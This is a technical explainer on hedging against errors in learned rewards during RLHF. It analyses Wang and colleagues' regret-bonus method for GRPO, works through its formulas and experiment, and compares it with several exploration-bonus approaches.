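In the example with a budget of 0.5, hedging still leaves a worst-case regret of 0.24, while learning which response is truly better would lower it to zero. If people can judge the two responses with reasonable effort, asking them is much better than hedging indefinitely, especially for a prompt that many users send. Hedging makes most sense when no more feedback is coming, or when it will come too late for the people using the model now.

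A bandit learner can't separate collecting data from choosing good actions, because it learns only from the actions it takes. Language model developers can sample a wide range of responses for people to compare, even from an older model, and still deploy a policy that rarely gives the weaker ones. Inverse-gap weighting therefore makes more sense for choosing which responses to send to annotators than for choosing which to give users.

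Keeping a response available for later training takes much less probability than hedging does. If the policy produces the response 5% of the time, 90 samples have about a 99% chance of including it. In the example, keeping the second response at 5% rather than zero lowers learned reward by only 0.005, compared with 0.04 for the full hedge.

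## Training language models to hedge

Training can't directly apply the water-filling policy because it works from a small sample of responses and adjusts the model's parameters rather than the probability of each response. Wang and colleagues therefore turn worst-case regret into a bonus on the learned reward. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization, leaves the rest of a GRPO training run unchanged.

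### From worst-case regret to a reward bonus

Apart from a constant, minimizing worst-case regret under a total budget means maximizing

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i)$$

Ordinary training already raises the first term. For the second term, suppose response $k$ has the largest index. Raising its probability by 0.01 lowers that index by $0.01\delta$, so the objective gains $0.01\delta$ on top of any change in expected reward. The exact gradient is therefore the one ordinary training would follow if response $k$, the adversary's target, had a reward $\delta$ higher than its score.

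The trouble is finding the target, which the policy rarely produces. If a sampled group doesn't contain it, the highest index in the group belongs to some other response, and that response would get the whole bonus. Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a softened version:

$$\tau \log \sum_i e^{(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i)/\tau}$$

This divides the bonus among all responses, with response $i$ getting $\delta$ times its share of the sum. The target gets almost all of the bonus when the temperature $\tau$ is near zero, and the bonus spreads out as $\tau$ rises.

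The softened maximum exceeds the true one by at most $\tau\log n$. With four responses and a temperature of 2, that is about 2.8, which is more than the range of scores in the running example. For texts of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is about 2,900, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a real model. Lowering the temperature would tighten the bound but make the bonus harder to estimate from samples.

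### Estimating the bonus from a group

The sum runs over every possible response, so training has to estimate it from samples. Samples from the policy over-represent common responses, which is corrected by dividing each sample's contribution by its probability. This gives rare responses very large weights, but a small group of samples contains few of them. Wang and colleagues prove an error bound for the estimate. For the four responses with a budget of 10 and a temperature of 2, the bound requires about 3,800 samples to hold with 95% confidence, while their training runs use 16. The gap is large, although such bounds are usually conservative.

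A second problem is that the term $\delta\pi_i$ practically vanishes for whole texts. A response of 100 tokens with an average probability of 45% each has a probability of about $2\times10^{-35}$, so the method can't tell a neglected response from a common one. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each sampled response's probability by the group's total, which gives it a share $p_k$. They also replace the budget with a scaled one, $\tilde\delta = (G/n)\delta$, where $G$ is the size of the group. Since $n$ is astronomically large, in practice they choose $\tilde\delta$ directly. After some canceling, the bonus for sampled response $k$ is

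$$b_k = \tilde\delta\; \frac{e^{(\hat r_k - \tilde\delta p_k)/\tau}}{\frac1G \sum_{l=1}^{G} \frac{1}{p_l}\, e^{(\hat r_l - \tilde\delta p_l)/\tau}}$$

Suppose a group contains each of the four responses once. Their probabilities already sum to 1, so rescaling doesn't change them. Wang and colleagues' default fixed budget is 2.5 per sampled response, so $\tilde\delta = 10$ for this group. Their main runs use a temperature of 2. The last two columns give each response's advantage, which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

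| Response | Learned reward | Share of probability | Bonus | Reward with bonus | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.38 | −1.57 | −1.54 |

The neglected second response overtakes the first, and its advantage is now four times as large. The fourth response gets almost as much bonus as the third, despite its poor score, because a temperature of 2 is high compared with the differences in score. This does little harm here because subtracting the average cancels whatever bonus the responses have in common, and the fourth response's advantage hardly changes. The first response's advantage falls mainly because it is the only one with almost no bonus.

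A budget of 10 is very large for these scores. The exact water-filling policy for that budget would give the four responses 28.5%, 27.5%, 24.5% and 19.5%. With the earlier budget of 0.5 and the same temperature, no bonus would exceed about 0.02, and the first response would still rank first. With a budget of 10 and a temperature of 0.1, the second response would get a bonus of 0.80 and the others less than 0.001 each.

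### Uneven probabilities

If these four were the only possible responses, the exact bonuses would be about 0.05, 4.19, 2.95 and 2.81, roughly ten times the estimates. The estimates are low because this policy is unlikely to produce a group that contains each response once. A response with 2% probability makes up a quarter of the group, so the formula treats it as a sample from 12.5 such responses and divides the budget among all of them.

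Longer responses make this much worse. Suppose the four responses are each 100 tokens long, with average token probabilities of 45%, 43%, 41% and 39%. The first response is then about 1.6 million times as probable as the fourth. The fourth response's tiny share dominates the sum in the formula, and the largest bonus in the group falls from 0.42 to about 0.00003.

Wang and colleagues assume in their argument for rescaling that all responses are roughly equally likely, which is far from true of sampled text. They don't describe any step that would even out the probabilities, such as averaging over tokens. If their code follows the formula exactly, the bonus must usually have been too small to matter for responses of any length. If the code includes such a step, the method they tested differs from the one they describe. Either way, anyone who wants to use the method should first check how large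 the bonuses are in practice.

The unsoftened version avoids this problem because it gives the full budget to the sampled response with the highest index. In the example, however, this would raise the second response's reward to 10.9. The advantages would become −0.48, 1.73, −0.57 and −0.68, so training would push down the best-scoring response almost as hard as the worst.

### A budget that grows with drift

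Because the learned reward tends to become less accurate as the policy drifts, Wang and colleagues let the budget grow during training:

$$\tilde\delta = \tilde\delta_0 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

They justify this with an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any $\lambda > 0$, the average size of the reward error on the policy's responses is at most

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log \sum_i \pi_{0,i}\, e^{\lambda |\hat r_i - r^*_i|}\Big)$$

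The second term depends only on the reference policy, so it stays fixed during training while the KL divergence grows. The divergence affects only the size of the bonus, and the method adds no KL penalty.

The inequality limits errors on responses that the policy produces, but the bonus goes to responses it rarely produces. Those responses' scores may be well tested if the reference policy often produced them. A growing budget can still make sense, because overrating the response the policy favors causes nearly as much regret as underrating the alternative. But the inequality doesn't determine how fast the budget should grow, so $\alpha$ has to be chosen by trial and error.

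In the reported runs, Wang and colleagues average the KL divergence over the last 20 updates and leave out the base budget $\tilde\delta_0$, so training starts as ordinary GRPO. With $\alpha = 10$, the scaled budget passes the fixed default of 40 once the KL divergence exceeds 4, and reaches about 320 at a divergence of 32.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with half a billion parameters, on opening messages from hh-rlhf, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The learned reward came from a reward model with 184 million parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs of responses labeled by a larger reward model, the judge. The two reward models then gave the higher score to the same response in 85.7% of 5,000 other pairs.

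Each run consisted of 300 updates, with 16 responses per prompt and at most 128 tokens per response. Every method ran with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest judge score as a gain over the initial model. PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, trains a second network to predict rewards.

| Method | Peak gain on the judge | Gain in learned reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
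|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bonus, softened, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret bonus, unsoftened | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Five reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM, which adds an information-based penalty | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
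| Value-robust correction | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The softened regret bonus beat GRPO by 0.16, or about 13%. The value-robust correction did worse than training with no correction, which fits the argument that guarding against low value is too cautious. Tuning may explain part of the gap between the two methods, though, because the value-robust runs used a fixed budget and the best regret runs used a growing one.

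Wang and colleagues also tried all four combinations of a fixed or growing budget with a softened or unsoftened bonus. Each change helped, and the two together worked best. The unsoftened bonus follows the theory most directly, yet it peaked below both GRPO and PPO. So the advantage over ordinary training depends on how the approximation works in practice, and couldn't have been predicted from the theorem alone.

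Two further settings varied the quality of the learned reward. Without the fine-tuning, the small reward model agreed with the judge on 73.6% of pairs, over-optimization was more severe, and the methods differed more. A reward model with 435 million parameters agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs, and the methods' curves were close together. This pattern would be expected if hedging helps only when the learned ranking is wrong, but any method that reduces over-optimization should show it too.

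### How much the result shows

The judge is a reward model, so a higher score may not mean that people would prefer the answers. The judge also labeled the pairs used to fine-tune the learned reward, guided the choice of settings, and determined which point in each run counts as the peak. A developer who had such a judge throughout training might use it directly as the reward.

The tuning also favored the new method. For the softened bonus with a growing budget, Wang and colleagues searched 20 combinations of $\alpha$ and temperature and chose the highest $\alpha$ they tried. They describe no comparable search for the baselines. They mention only one set of 512 held-out prompts, so they seem to have used the same prompts to choose the settings and to report the result. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best of many settings will look somewhat better than it is. The plots show the variation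 between seeds, but the table of peaks gives no margin of error.

All the baselines ran without a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't compare the bonus with the most common safeguard. The policy was very small by current standards, and the limit of 128 tokens excluded most long answers. No other group seems to have published a replication or a detailed criticism yet.

Even if the gain is real, hedging may not have caused it. The runs recorded the learned reward, the judge's score and the KL divergence from the reference policy, but not how much probability the trained model gave to near-best outputs. A policy that gives a single answer can have the same KL divergence as one that divides its probability among several good answers.

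At least one other explanation is plausible. If all the responses in a group have equal probabilities, the bonus depends only on their scores and grows faster than the score does. The bonus then makes training concentrate more on the best few responses in each group, an effect unrelated to neglect. A run that kept the bonus but left out the term $\tilde\delta p_k$ would separate the two effects. Tracking how much probability the policy keeps on the initial model's best responses would also help.

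The method can't do much for a response that is already very rare, because only sampled responses get a bonus. A group of 16 contains a response with 2% probability about 28% of the time, and one with 0.1% probability less than 2% of the time. Unlike inverse probability scaling, the regret bonus doesn't compensate for this rarity. The method should therefore work best early in training, while good responses are still common enough to sample. The reported runs instead start with a budget of zero and raise it as the policy drifts.

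### Bonuses for collecting new feedback

Exploration bonuses, an old idea in reinforcement learning, also favor rare or uncertain responses, but their purpose is to get people to judge those responses. The new comparisons can then correct a bonus that went to a bad response, but Wang and colleagues' method doesn't collect any.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, study online RLHF, in which each round of training collects comparisons of the latest policy's responses. They show that, in theory, one popular kind of exploration bonus doesn't encourage exploration. It trains the reward model both to fit people's choices and to maximize the penalized reward that the best policy could get. Under the usual KL penalty, this leaves the resulting policy unchanged, because adding a constant to every score can raise that maximum without limit. Under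 some other penalties, including forward KL, the bonus favors responses that the reference policy already gives often. Published methods based on this bonus do explore, but only because their approximations change it.

Their replacement term rewards the policy for giving less probability to responses sampled from the reference policy. They apply it only to responses that lost a comparison, to avoid suppressing good answers. The probability this frees can go to any other response, so the term doesn't single out near-best outputs, which the regret bonus is meant to do.

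With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, three versions of the term produced responses that beat the starting model's responses 74.3 to 75.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% for DPO. The policy sampled more responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but the variety of its wording barely changed. The proportion of distinct word pairs was 0.270 for DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with the new term.

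A test on mathematics gives better evidence that such a bonus can recover good answers, because it directly measures whether the model can produce them, which Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't. Li and colleagues removed every problem that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. When the trained models had 16 attempts at each problem in three benchmarks, the average success rate was about 62 to 63% with the bonus and 57% with DPO. But a program checked the answers used in training, so training was unlikely to promote a rare answer that only looked good.

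The same is true of several methods that *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) briefly surveys. One of them gives extra weight to correct but improbable solutions, which is close to what the regret bonus aims to do.

### Rare in the data instead of rare under the policy

A bonus can also depend on how well past comparisons cover a response, whatever its probability under the policy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each response by 512 numbers computed from a language model's internal state, and each pair of responses by the difference $\psi$ between their two lists. The uncertainty about the pair is

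$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale and the matrix $V$ accumulates the differences from all past comparisons. After $N$ comparisons along one direction, the uncertainty in that direction shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, while it stays high in directions that nobody has tested. A new wording of a well-tested answer therefore gets little bonus, even if its exact text has never come up before. The regret bonus has no such protection, because it treats every text as a separate response.

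Zhang and colleagues add $b$ to a measure of how much more probable a response is than under the reference policy, then pass the sum through an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on how training has already changed the response's probability. If the measure is −2, because the response has become rarer, an uncertainty of 1 nearly doubles the push to make it more likely. If the measure is +1, the same uncertainty nearly halves the push. The bonus mostly protects poorly tested responses that training is making less likely.

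After three rounds, the method scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 40.1 for the best competing exploration bonus and 36.1 for DPO. The collected comparisons also covered a wider range of responses. But the results depended heavily on the bonus's weight. On prompts like those used in training, doubling it lowered the win rate from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as DPO's 72.5%.

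Another approach uses uncertainty only to choose which responses people judge, and adds nothing to the reward. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sample 16 responses to a prompt, score them with 100 variants of the reward model, and request a judgment on the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the variants. In one example, the most informative pair gave different answers to a question about sentiment, while the least informative pair gave the same answer in different words.

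Asghari and colleagues used a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a larger reward model in place of human judges, and needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard RLHF with 200,000. This gain comes from the whole system, which also updates the policy and the reward model continually. They project a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. They test the final model by always taking its most probable next token, so users would see none of the exploration. But the candidates still come from the current policy, so an output it almost never produces has little chance of being judged.

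### When uncertainty should lower a score

The same uncertainty can justify either a bonus or a penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives both from one formula. If the reward of a response is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the adjusted reward is

$$m \pm \frac{s^2}{2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The minus sign comes from an adversary who makes the reward distribution more pessimistic. The plus sign comes from a Bayesian model in which the probability that a response counts as optimal grows exponentially with its reward.

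Suppose the first response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the second has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 1. With the plus sign, the adjusted rewards are 1.005 and 1.025, so the second response is better. With the minus sign, they are 0.995 and 0.775, and the first is clearly better. The bonus depends on the exponential assumption as well as on the uncertainty. A Bayesian who maximizes expected reward would use the unadjusted means, 1.0 and 0.9.

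Whether to add or subtract uncertainty should depend on what happens after the policy gives the response. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty, then collects a new comparison and refits the reward in every round, so an overrated response doesn't stay overrated for long. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty when choosing the best of $N$ sampled responses, which suits a system that gives the chosen response straight to a user and learns nothing from the result.
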